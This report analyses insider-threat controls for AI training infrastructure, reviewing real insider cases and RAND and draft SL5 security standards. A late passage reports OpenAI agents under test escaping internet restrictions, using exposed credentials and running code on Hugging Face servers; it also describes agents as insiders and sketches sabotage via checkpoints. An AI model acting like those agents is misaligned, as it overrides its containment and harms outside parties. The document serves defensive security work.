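# Insider threat controls and multi-party authorisation for AI training infrastructure

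## Training clusters and the people who can reach them

An AI training cluster is a group of linked computers on which a company or university trains large AI models. Accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that training needs, do most of the computing, and a large cluster holds thousands of them. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Many people need access to keep a cluster running, including researchers who start and correct training jobs, administrators who repair machines and grant permissions, and often staff of the firms that supply the hardware or own the building. An insider threat is the danger that someone with such access does harm with it, on purpose or by mistake. One defence is multi-party authorisation, a technical rule that blocks a sensitive action, such as copying the weights, until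 someone other than the requester approves it.

### The four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a cluster into four zones, using a scheme that NIST first drew up for scientific supercomputers. The computing zone contains the accelerators. Very fast links join the chips inside each rack, and a second network joins the racks so that they work as one machine. The data storage zone keeps the training data and the saved copies of the model. The access zone checks the identity of users and administrators, gives them a command line or a web portal, and moves data into and out of the cluster. Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines, assign permissions, schedule jobs and collect the logs.

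A researcher with an ordinary account can run jobs in the computing zone and read some of the data in storage. An administrator in the management zone can change what happens in all the other zones, and may also control the logs that would show the change. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff vetting to other work, so it does not address a technician who physically removes a disk from a server.

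### One training job, from code to checkpoint

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six open models, the largest with about 379 billion weights. In NIST's terms, an engineer enters through the access zone and submits the training code and settings to a small in-house program, which can launch a run, stop it, or recover it from the last good save. That program passes the job to Slurm, a common scheduler, in the management zone. Slurm assigns machines to the job and ranks it against other jobs on the cluster.

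The job now runs in the computing zone, on machines with eight accelerators each. The model is far too big for one accelerator, so the training software spreads the weights over all of them, and the machines fetch each layer from one another as they need it. About every 250 training steps, the machines jointly save the current weights, and the extra data needed to resume from that point, to the storage zone as a checkpoint. The team deletes most old checkpoints and usually keeps one from every 5,000 steps. A scheduled program also copies finished checkpoints to Amazon S3, a commercial storage service, in case the cluster's file system fails. The weights are therefore held in the accelerators' memory, in the cluster's storage and on another company's servers, and different people look after each.

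Engineers cannot leave such a run unattended for long. Guo and Tomlinson write that in the largest AI data centres hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. The K2 Team's software restarts failed jobs automatically, and a monitor checks every half hour whether the loss (the model's prediction error) has jumped. Even so, the largest model's main training run had to go back past its latest checkpoint 40 times. Once, the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and training got past the problem only after a rollback to an earlier one. The team had deliberately built no safeguard against this loop, so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to decide how far back to go.

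The team reserves the word "intervention" for deliberate human changes to a run's settings, data or code. These changes are ordinary work, but sabotage would look the same from outside. A rule forbidding them would be useless, so the cluster has to allow them and somehow check them.

The K2 Team releases its weights publicly, so theft was not a concern. A company that keeps its weights secret has to guard much the same access path, though the components differ. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), now more than two years old, describes clusters that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and use Kubernetes as the scheduler to place and manage workloads.

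### Root access, and why encrypted storage does not stop it

Root access is full administrative control of a machine. On Linux, which most clusters run, it belongs to the account with user ID 0, and the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page states that programs running under that ID "bypass all kernel permission checks". The kernel is the core of the operating system, the part that decides who may read which file. A permission that keeps a researcher out of a colleague's folder therefore does nothing against root. Someone with root can normally also read the memory of other programs, install software, and edit the logs on that machine. (A still lower layer exists: the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard through which administrators can control a server remotely whatever its operating system is doing.)

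Encrypting stored checkpoints protects them from someone who steals a disk, but training ordinarily requires decrypted weights. When a job starts, the machine obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into memory. Anyone with root access to that machine can then copy the weights from memory, take the key, or use the job's own permission to fetch the whole checkpoint. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts weights with the master keys behind website certificates. Those keys can be kept offline in a guarded device, whereas weights are useful only while they are loaded on machines that people and programs can reach.

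Spreading the weights over many machines gives limited protection against insiders. In the layout the K2 Team used for its largest model, every machine gathers each layer in turn during each training step, so a person with root access to a single machine could in principle collect the entire model one layer at a time.

Confidential computing is meant to address this gap. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, it encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only inside an isolated area of the hardware, which should protect the data even when the operating system is compromised. It is usually combined with attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it is running. A separate key server can check that statement before releasing the key to the weights. The chipmaker NVIDIA promises in its *Trust & Threat Model* that people with privileged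 access to the host or the data centre should not be able to see weights or keys through normal platform controls. The same document excludes physical attack, side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example), faulty code inside the protected area, and a compromised administrator of the key server. The last exclusion matters most here because confidential computing shifts much of the power of root access to the person who decides which software may receive the keys.

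### Theft, sabotage and unauthorised use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists three dangers from a rogue insider: copying of the weights, sabotage of AI research, and catastrophic misuse of a model inside the company. The categories here are slightly wider, with theft also covering research secrets and unauthorised use also covering computing power.

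Once a copy of the weights has been stolen, whoever holds it can train away its safety measures, and the developer cannot switch it off. The final weights of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte drive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that one compromised insider could carry off years of research in minutes. For weights, the time depends on the connection. Copying 758 gigabytes takes about an hour and forty minutes at one gigabit per second. An egress limit, which caps the rate of outgoing data, would stretch that to almost nine days if set at one megabyte per second, and somebody may notice in that time. Egress limits do little to protect research secrets, because a training method can fit in a few pages of text or in an employee's memory. RAND (2026) treats these secrets as a separate problem and extends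 to them a framework it had written for weights.

A saboteur must be able to change something but may never copy a file. Delaney and colleagues list the likely targets as training data generated by other models, the tasks and graders in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the evaluations, and the training code. A small early change can pass into later models and may be hard to tell from a bug. Restricting access to the weights does not protect against this, because a person can corrupt a model without being able to read it.

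Unauthorised use may also stay entirely inside the cluster, where an egress limit would not catch it. Developers often keep test versions of a model that lack the safety filters customers get, and an employee with access could ask one for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An insider might also use the company's accelerators for a private project, such as retraining a copy of the model for an unapproved purpose.

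### Who counts as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the US government's definitions to two elements: authorised access and a harmful action, whether or not the person intended harm. Accidents therefore count. An engineer who mistakenly sends data to the wrong address can expose the weights as thoroughly as a spy could.

Researchers and administrators are the most obvious people with access to a training cluster, and their access differs. Researchers know which experiments matter and may change code and data every day, so they are well placed to steal secrets or commit sabotage. Administrators may know little about the model but have root access, often to many machines. Contractors can do either job, but they usually have a shorter history at the company on which to judge them.

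A supplier's staff are easier to overlook because they work for another company. A developer that rents its cluster depends on cloud engineers who run the underlying systems and on technicians with physical access to the machines. In a May 2024 post, OpenAI said neither group should be able to reach the weights without authorisation, and it also raised the case of an adversary who abuses their credentials or recruits them.

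That case blurs the line between insider and outsider. Someone who logs in with a stolen password is strictly an outsider, but their activity on the cluster looks like permitted use of a valid account. Delaney and colleagues exclude outside hackers unless they collude with an insider. The distinction matters less for access controls, since a limit on what an account can do applies to whoever is using it. *AI Security Priorities* describes a further variant, in which people use stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote technical jobs. Their access is genuine, but the employer granted it under a false identity.

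AI agents are the newest addition to the list. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, running commands and editing code, so it needs credentials much as an employee does. Guo and Tomlinson count agents as insiders in their draft. Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from humans. Most existing rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover agents. Pistillo and colleagues' evidence for harmful intent comes largely from staged tests, which they concede may not predict behaviour in real use. But the case for treating agents as insiders does not depend much on intent, because an agent that misreads its instructions can delete a checkpoint just as a careless engineer can. OpenAI has begun to act on a similar view. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*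 (2026) reports that the company has reduced standing privileges (access that is always switched on) in its research environment and now requires stronger isolation for workloads that run code written by a model.

### Four controls

Under restricted root access, nobody has full administrative control by default. People and programs get only the rights they need for a task, for only as long as they need them, and emergency access triggers an alert and a later review. Restricting root access mainly protects against theft, but it also makes sabotage harder to hide because fewer people can alter the logs.

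Verified software means that a machine runs a program only if signed records show that a known build system produced it from reviewed source code. It is mainly meant to prevent sabotage, but it also stops a thief from running his own copying program on machines that hold the weights.

With in-house hardware, the developer designs or controls the chips and servers itself, including the root of trust (the small circuit that checks the first code a machine runs). This helps protect against theft and sabotage by suppliers' staff or through tampered parts, but does little about the developer's own employees unless other controls restrict them.

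Multi-party authorisation can guard against all three harms if a second person must approve reading the weights, changing the training code and starting a large job. It fails if the two people conspire or if the approver accepts the request without checking it.

None of these controls works well alone. An approval rule offers little protection if the requester has root on the machine that enforces it and can switch it off. A signature on reviewed code proves nothing if the same person can write and approve the code.

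### Why the public evidence is thin

Evidence on these controls comes from reports of actual cases, threat analyses, companies' accounts of their own systems, research into hardware and firmware flaws, experiments, and some cost figures. Much of it is indirect. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres still lack established security standards, so there is no common measure for comparing companies' defences.

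Secrecy is the larger obstacle, and developers have decent reasons for it. A detailed account of who can approve what, and which behaviour raises an alarm, would help the insiders these controls are meant to stop. Delaney and colleagues generally argue for more disclosure, but they want developers to send this material to regulators in a confidential annex. They observe that companies rarely publish penetration tests (staged attacks on their own systems) for the same reason. In its June 2024 account of its clusters, OpenAI explains how staff obtain access to the weights but says that details of its detection systems are "intentionally withheld". It also mentions a penetration test by an outside consultancy without giving the findings.

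Companies also have less admirable reasons to keep incidents quiet, such as embarrassment and the fear of losing customers. An incident becomes public only if somebody detects it and then chooses, or is required, to disclose it. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and it excludes any insider skilled enough to leave no trace.

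## Reported insider cases at AI companies

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best documented insider case at an AI company because it went through trial and sentencing. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2024 announcement of his arrest, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the models and the software that runs the clusters. Part of that software ranks training jobs and assigns them to chips, as Slurm did for the K2 Team.

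### Copied documents at Google and xAI

Ding copied files from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The method prosecutors described needed no special skill. He copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. Prosecutors say this got the files past Google's data loss prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving the network. The first indictment listed more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

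The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published the day after the verdict in January 2026, reports prosecutors' claim that Ding took over two thousand pages. They covered the architecture of Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors did not claim that he took any model weights. But the documents would be very useful to anyone building a rival cluster, and Ding was telling investors that he could build one by copying and modifying Google's technology. While still employed by Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He spent almost five months in China between October 2022 and March 2023, in the middle of the period when he was uploading files.

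Google noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first one. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* recounts from court records how an alert about some uploads led an internal investigator to question him. Ding replied that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. Prosecutors say that in the same week a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building three times to make it look as if he were there. Ding soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. In the two weeks before he resigned, he had also downloaded the files to his own computer. Shortly after the resignation, Google found out that he had presented his company at an investor conference, and the case went to the FBI.

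The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges, but the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reasoning that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to twelve months in prison less one day and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. His lawyers had asked for three months of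 home confinement. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Restricting root access would have made no difference in Ding's case. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), by the law firm BakerHostetler, stresses that he used routine credentials and approved tools, within what his job allowed. Verified software on the cluster would not have stopped him either, because he did the copying on a laptop. Designing its own AI chips may have added to Google's loss, since those designs were part of what he took. Least privilege might have limited the loss, but it is hard to say by how much, because someone who writes software for a cluster needs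 to know a good deal about its chips. Requiring a second person to approve exports of confidential documents would have helped only if some system recognised a PDF of pasted notes as an export.

Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts seems to fit this case better, though it is presumably harder to enforce at a company that sells cloud storage. BakerHostetler advises combining technical signals with behavioural ones, such as undisclosed outside business or travel that does not fit the job. Google had both kinds by early 2023, but it is unclear whether anyone there could see them all together.

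By March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice had announced a second case involving Google. A grand jury indicted three engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The alleged secrets concern processors for mobile devices, so the case is relevant to AI training only as a sign that insiders target chip designs more widely. BakerHostetler notes that in this case too Google spotted suspicious activity and reported it.

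xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made a similar accusation against a former engineer in a civil suit in August 2025. It alleged that Xuechen Li, who had worked on Grok, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These are an employer's claims against someone joining a competitor, and a civil suit involves no criminal finding. If they are accurate, the case resembles Ding's in the respect that matters for controls: an engineer copied material that his job allowed him to read. The same partial remedies apply, with the addition that a company can narrow an employee's access once it knows that he is leaving.

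### A recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of secretly intercepting conversations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. They found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times.

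OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Only executives and their assistants could book it, and prosecutors say Alfozan was not authorised to enter. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) describes the rest of the criminal complaint. The recorder was a small circuit board with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, a type that sells for $24. The room had no camera in late September, but other cameras in the building recorded Alfozan nearby at about that time. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. The company says its AI models helped trace the device to him. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

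Prosecutors also describe preparations on OpenAI's own systems. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that for about a month, up to 16 September, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI assistant about the calendars and capabilities of meeting rooms. He also allegedly asked for details of a visit by officials of a Saudi ministry, including any related messages on Slack, the company's chat system. An account associated with his wife was used to ask another chatbot how to build the recorder and encrypt its memory card. Investigators seem to have read these questions after the device was found, and there is no public sign that the questions raised an alarm when they were asked.

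The memory card in the device yielded no files, but in a filing of 23 November, prosecutors reported hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, and many of those included "discussions of what may be trade secrets". Alfozan had apparently sorted the files by date, kept AI-generated transcripts of some, and uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. Antena 3 gives a total of more than 160 hours. The FBI dates the recorder's installation to about 28 September, two days before staff found it. If prosecutors are right about the recordings from earlier that month, weeks of recording went unnoticed before staff found the device.

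Lawyers for the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case deny that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia or has covert ties to its government, and they describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. Prosecutors point to his frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* reports that the indictment of 27 October covers the interception of conversations and does not include trade-secret theft or espionage. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors immediately asked the court to reverse that order, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December.

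OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is plausible because the alleged conduct did not require access to a training machine. All four controls protect computers rather than the conversations a microphone can pick up. The ordinary defences against microphones are locked rooms and regular searches, and a search worked in this case. Least privilege could help a little, because an internal assistant could be set to withhold executives' meeting locations from engineers.

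### Who could read what at OpenAI

Alfozan's alleged use of the assistant fits a wider complaint about OpenAI. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an account carried by The Indian Express, that staff had been warning the company's leaders about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This was because OpenAI kept most of its code in one large shared repository. It had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

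The repository was so large and dense that an intruder would have struggled to find anything, which may have given it some protection. Reuters notes that AI agents can now sift through that much material. This makes loose permissions more dangerous than they were a few years ago. Most employees never open most of what they are allowed to read, but an assistant that searches everything on their behalf can use all of it.

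Three of the sources also said that employees often modified internal tools for their own work, and that OpenAI did not always check the changes for security problems. These tools included the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers test new models.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. It said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or other critical details of its models, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. OpenAI's reply mostly describes what the shared repository contains and does not contradict the claim that anyone with access to the code could read across projects. But Reuters'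 sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe is from years ago, so their account is better evidence of OpenAI's past practices than of its current ones.

Outsiders have benefited from this openness at least twice. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, although the company said he reached only Slack channels open to all staff. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Hacktron reported its findings to OpenAI, which thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

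### Three disputed dismissals

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. A company spokesman quoted by Infobae said an investigation had confirmed that the three handled sensitive information outside established procedures and broke the company's trust. OpenAI did not specify the information or describe the alleged mishandling. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential data with an outside AI safety organisation. In a published letter about the circumstances of their dismissal, the researchers argued that such abrupt firings could leave employees unsure of where they stand and undermine a culture in which researchers can raise safety concerns.

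No court has examined either account, and too little is public to determine who is right. This could still be an insider incident even if the motive was good, but outsiders cannot judge whether any sharing did harm.

The case shows a difficulty with multi-party authorisation. A rule requiring a second person to approve the release of confidential research would have exposed this disagreement before anything left the company. But if the approvers all answer to management, the same rule lets management stop a safety researcher from showing outsiders a problem it wants kept quiet. A developer that adopts such a rule probably needs to let people outside the line of command decide some requests, or to keep a protected channel to regulators.

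### Sabotage and unreviewed changes

Public cases of sabotage are much rarer than cases of copying. In the closest example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial models were unaffected and that online claims about the damage were greatly exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

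ByteDance did not explain the method in detail, but unconfirmed posts online described malicious code hidden in saved model files (checkpoints). This is technically feasible because some common checkpoint formats can carry code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. If that is what happened, software verification could have stopped it, but only if the checks covered checkpoints as well as the programs that read them. Multi-party authorisation would also have helped if it covered changes to anything that other people's training jobs depend on. Controls designed for training clusters would probably have mattered more in this case than in any of the others.

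Two incidents at xAI in 2025 involved changes to the system prompt of its deployed chatbot, Grok. A system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer that users do not normally see. In February, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish the prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

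By xAI's account, a review rule existed in May and someone bypassed it. Under multi-party authorisation, the production system would have enforced that rule by refusing the unreviewed prompt. Users noticed both edits quickly because Grok was answering in public, but they would not see an equally small edit to training data or to a grader.

In a July 2026 case, the insiders were AI agents. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that OpenAI was testing them on cyberattack tasks, using models that lacked the usual safety restrictions. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents got past the limits meant to keep them off the internet, used exposed credentials and flaws in shared infrastructure, and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI accepted responsibility,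 and in August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. Narrower credentials and stronger isolation would have addressed this more directly than approval rules, because an agent that has escaped its limits does not request approval before acting.

### Weights

No insider is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The two best-known leaks came through outside recipients. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked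 a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

An insider at one of Mistral's customers leaked miqu. None of the four controls inside Mistral's own cluster could have affected the leak, because Mistral had already given the customer the file. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help trace a leak afterwards. To prevent such a leak, the developer would have to keep the weights on its own machines and let customers only send queries, or supply the weights in a form that runs only inside protected hardware.

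The public record does not show why there is no known theft of weights. Companies may guard weights better than documents, as OpenAI claims to do. Thieves may prefer documents, which are smaller and stay useful for longer than any single model. A theft may also have gone unnoticed or unreported.

### The cases against the four controls

The table gives a judgement on whether each control, if in place and working, would have stopped the conduct described. For cases that rest on allegations or a company's own account, the judgement assumes that these are true.

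| Case | Restricted root access and least privilege | Verified software | In-house hardware | Multi-party authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of theft, appealing) | Partly: fewer files within reach | No | No | Partly: only if a system recognised the export |
| Li, xAI (alleged in a civil suit) | Partly: fewer files within reach | No | No | Partly: only if a system recognised the export |
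| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged, denies it) | Slightly: less help from the internal assistant | No | No | No |
| Three researchers, OpenAI (disputed) | Partly, though safety work needs broad access | No | No | Partly: approval before sharing outside |
| Intern, ByteDance (company's account) | Partly: less able to alter others' jobs | Probably, if it covered checkpoints | No | Probably, if it covered shared files |
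| Prompt edits, xAI (company's account) | Partly: fewer people able to edit | Yes, if it covered prompts | No | Yes, if the system enforced it |
| Agents under test, OpenAI (company's account) | Partly: narrower credentials | Little | No | Little |
| LLaMA and miqu leaks (outside recipients) | No | No | No | No |

None of the cases selected here involves a tampered chip or a supplier's technician, so in-house hardware would not have prevented any of them. Their absence is only weak evidence that such acts are rare, because hidden firmware changes are among the hardest insider acts to detect. These cases therefore don't establish whether in-house hardware is worth its price.

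The bias towards documents is at least as strong. Ding, Li and the three researchers had, or allegedly had, confidential information that they were entitled to read, and Alfozan allegedly collected more by listening. Controls on root access do little to prevent either. But abuse of root access can be harder to detect, because an administrator with root can edit the logs that would reveal him, while Ding left copies in an account on his employer's own cloud. The reported cases therefore don't show that root access matters less than document permissions. The law also affects which cases become public. Prosecutors have well-established statutes against stealing trade secrets and bugging rooms, whereas an engineer who quietly sabotages a training run may face only dismissal, which his employer has little reason to announce.

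No report describes an employee misusing an unfiltered internal model, a danger raised in the previous section, though Transformer lists it among the biggest worries about such models. An employee could do this without stealing a file or using a recorder, and the only evidence might be a chat log that nobody reads.

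## Threat models, draft standards and company policies

Nobody has publicly reported an insider stealing a frontier model's weights, so the people who write security standards for AI developers cannot learn from past thefts which controls work, and they start from hypothetical attacks instead. Much of the current work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) that sets out five Security Levels for protecting weights.

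### Deriving controls without incident data

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the skill, time and money available for a single operation. The classes range from an amateur with a few days and about a thousand dollars to a state's top-priority operation with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

The researchers then listed the routes by which any of these attackers might reach the weights. They included a route if they found evidence that it had worked against a real digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or, in a few cases, if several experts vouched for it without public evidence. The list has 38 routes in nine categories, which include stolen credentials, supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins and human intelligence (bribing or blackmailing an employee, for example).

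The researchers estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed by each route. In an example from RAND's (2024) announcement of the report, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. Each Security Level is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker.

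An amateur can rarely afford to bribe an administrator, but a criminal syndicate might. A standard meant to stop syndicates therefore needs controls that still work when one administrator is dishonest, such as a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights. Unlike a list of past incidents, reasoning from attackers' abilities can also justify defences against attacks that nobody has yet seen at an AI company, such as tampered chips.

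The estimates depend on the judgement of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and only two specialised in insider threats. Most of them commented on a minority of the routes, and the published scores are rounded averages, so the score for bribery may depend on a handful of opinions. The interviewees sometimes disagreed significantly. Nobody has tested these scores, which are structured expert judgement, against outcomes, and doing so would probably be difficult while thefts remain so rare or so well hidden.

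Scoring the routes separately can also understate the overall risk. Suppose a developer's defences cut the chance of success on each of 31 routes to 5 per cent. If those chances were independent, an attacker who could try every route would still have about an 80 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers have fewer attempts because a failure may expose them, and an insider may get only one. Still, a developer could address every item on the list and remain exposed. The method is probably more reliable as a checklist of things to defend than as a measure of how safe a developer is.

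### Insiders on RAND's scale

RAND defines its security levels by attacker, so whether a level covers an insider depends on who the insider is working for. The table's entries for SL4 and SL5 are inferences from RAND's attacker classes and its inclusion of human intelligence as an attack route.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Insiders covered |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None |
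| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and individual insiders | A dishonest or disgruntled employee without a state's help |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state agencies | Also an employee whom such an agency recruits or plants |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | Also an employee with a state's full resources behind him |

A developer at SL2 may therefore be reasonably safe from ordinary hackers and have no particular defence against its own staff.

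RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and left out the model's integrity and the misuse of legitimate interfaces. A high rating on RAND's security levels is therefore no assurance against sabotage or against an employee who misuses an unfiltered model. RAND also assumed that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent. That assumption looks weaker for a model like the K2 Team's largest, whose final weights would fit on a one-terabyte drive.

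Several of the measures that RAND urged developers to adopt first target insiders. It advised them to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and set up insider threat programmes. Such programmes combine computer logs with information from managers and personnel departments to spot employees who may do harm. RAND also recommended hardened interfaces, which let staff use a model without being able to copy it. This seems practical because, as RAND observes, most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted permission to read them. In 2024 RAND judged that none of its priority measures was in wide use and that developers could adopt all of them within a year.

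RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 specific controls for SL3, the first level that covers insiders. Developers could introduce the controls in stages over six to twelve months. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which includes entries for insider threat programmes and for "dual authorization", NIST's term for approval by two people.

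A company and an outside auditor can argue more usefully about RAND's 262 numbered controls than about a phrase such as "strong insider protection". Finding all 262 in place would show that the company followed RAND's advice, but the auditor would still have to judge whether that advice would stop a determined administrator.

### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists, is drafting a standard for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1). They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings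 and hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that a private company's vetting will sometimes fail against a capable state, so no employee should be able to do serious damage alone. Unlike RAND's 2024 report, their draft covers sabotage, because it aims to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. They also treat a misaligned AI model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) as a distinct kind of insider. This version contains no measures specific to such models, but they think that defences against states would also help considerably against them.

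The central idea is to keep model weights in an enclave, a smaller and stricter zone within a research network that is itself entirely cut off from the internet. The enclave occupies a single building and contains every system that directly handles a protected model's weights. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth keeps anyone from sending the weights out quickly, even if other defences fail. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks. The paper acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

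Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This would change daily work a great deal. Engineers like the K2 Team's, who sometimes changed a run's code partway through, would need to have any new code tested and signed first. The rule is useful because this delay gives other people a chance to see a saboteur's change before it runs.

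The rules are looser outside the enclave. Researchers, and AI models running their own experiments, may execute code that has not passed full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. The looser rules are meant to keep research fast, but a saboteur could still spoil experiments, or bias the results that later training decisions depend on, without touching the weights.

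Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. The lowest, SenL-1, covers ordinary corporate access, and the highest, SenL-5, covers the custodians of the weights. Monitoring grows with the level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most restricted systems. So do the obligations in the employment agreement:

- At SenL-1 and SenL-2, employees sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring.
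- At SenL-3, they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At SenL-4, they also give notice of travel and acknowledge the two-person rule.
- At SenL-5, they also follow special procedures for custodians and accept restrictions after they leave.

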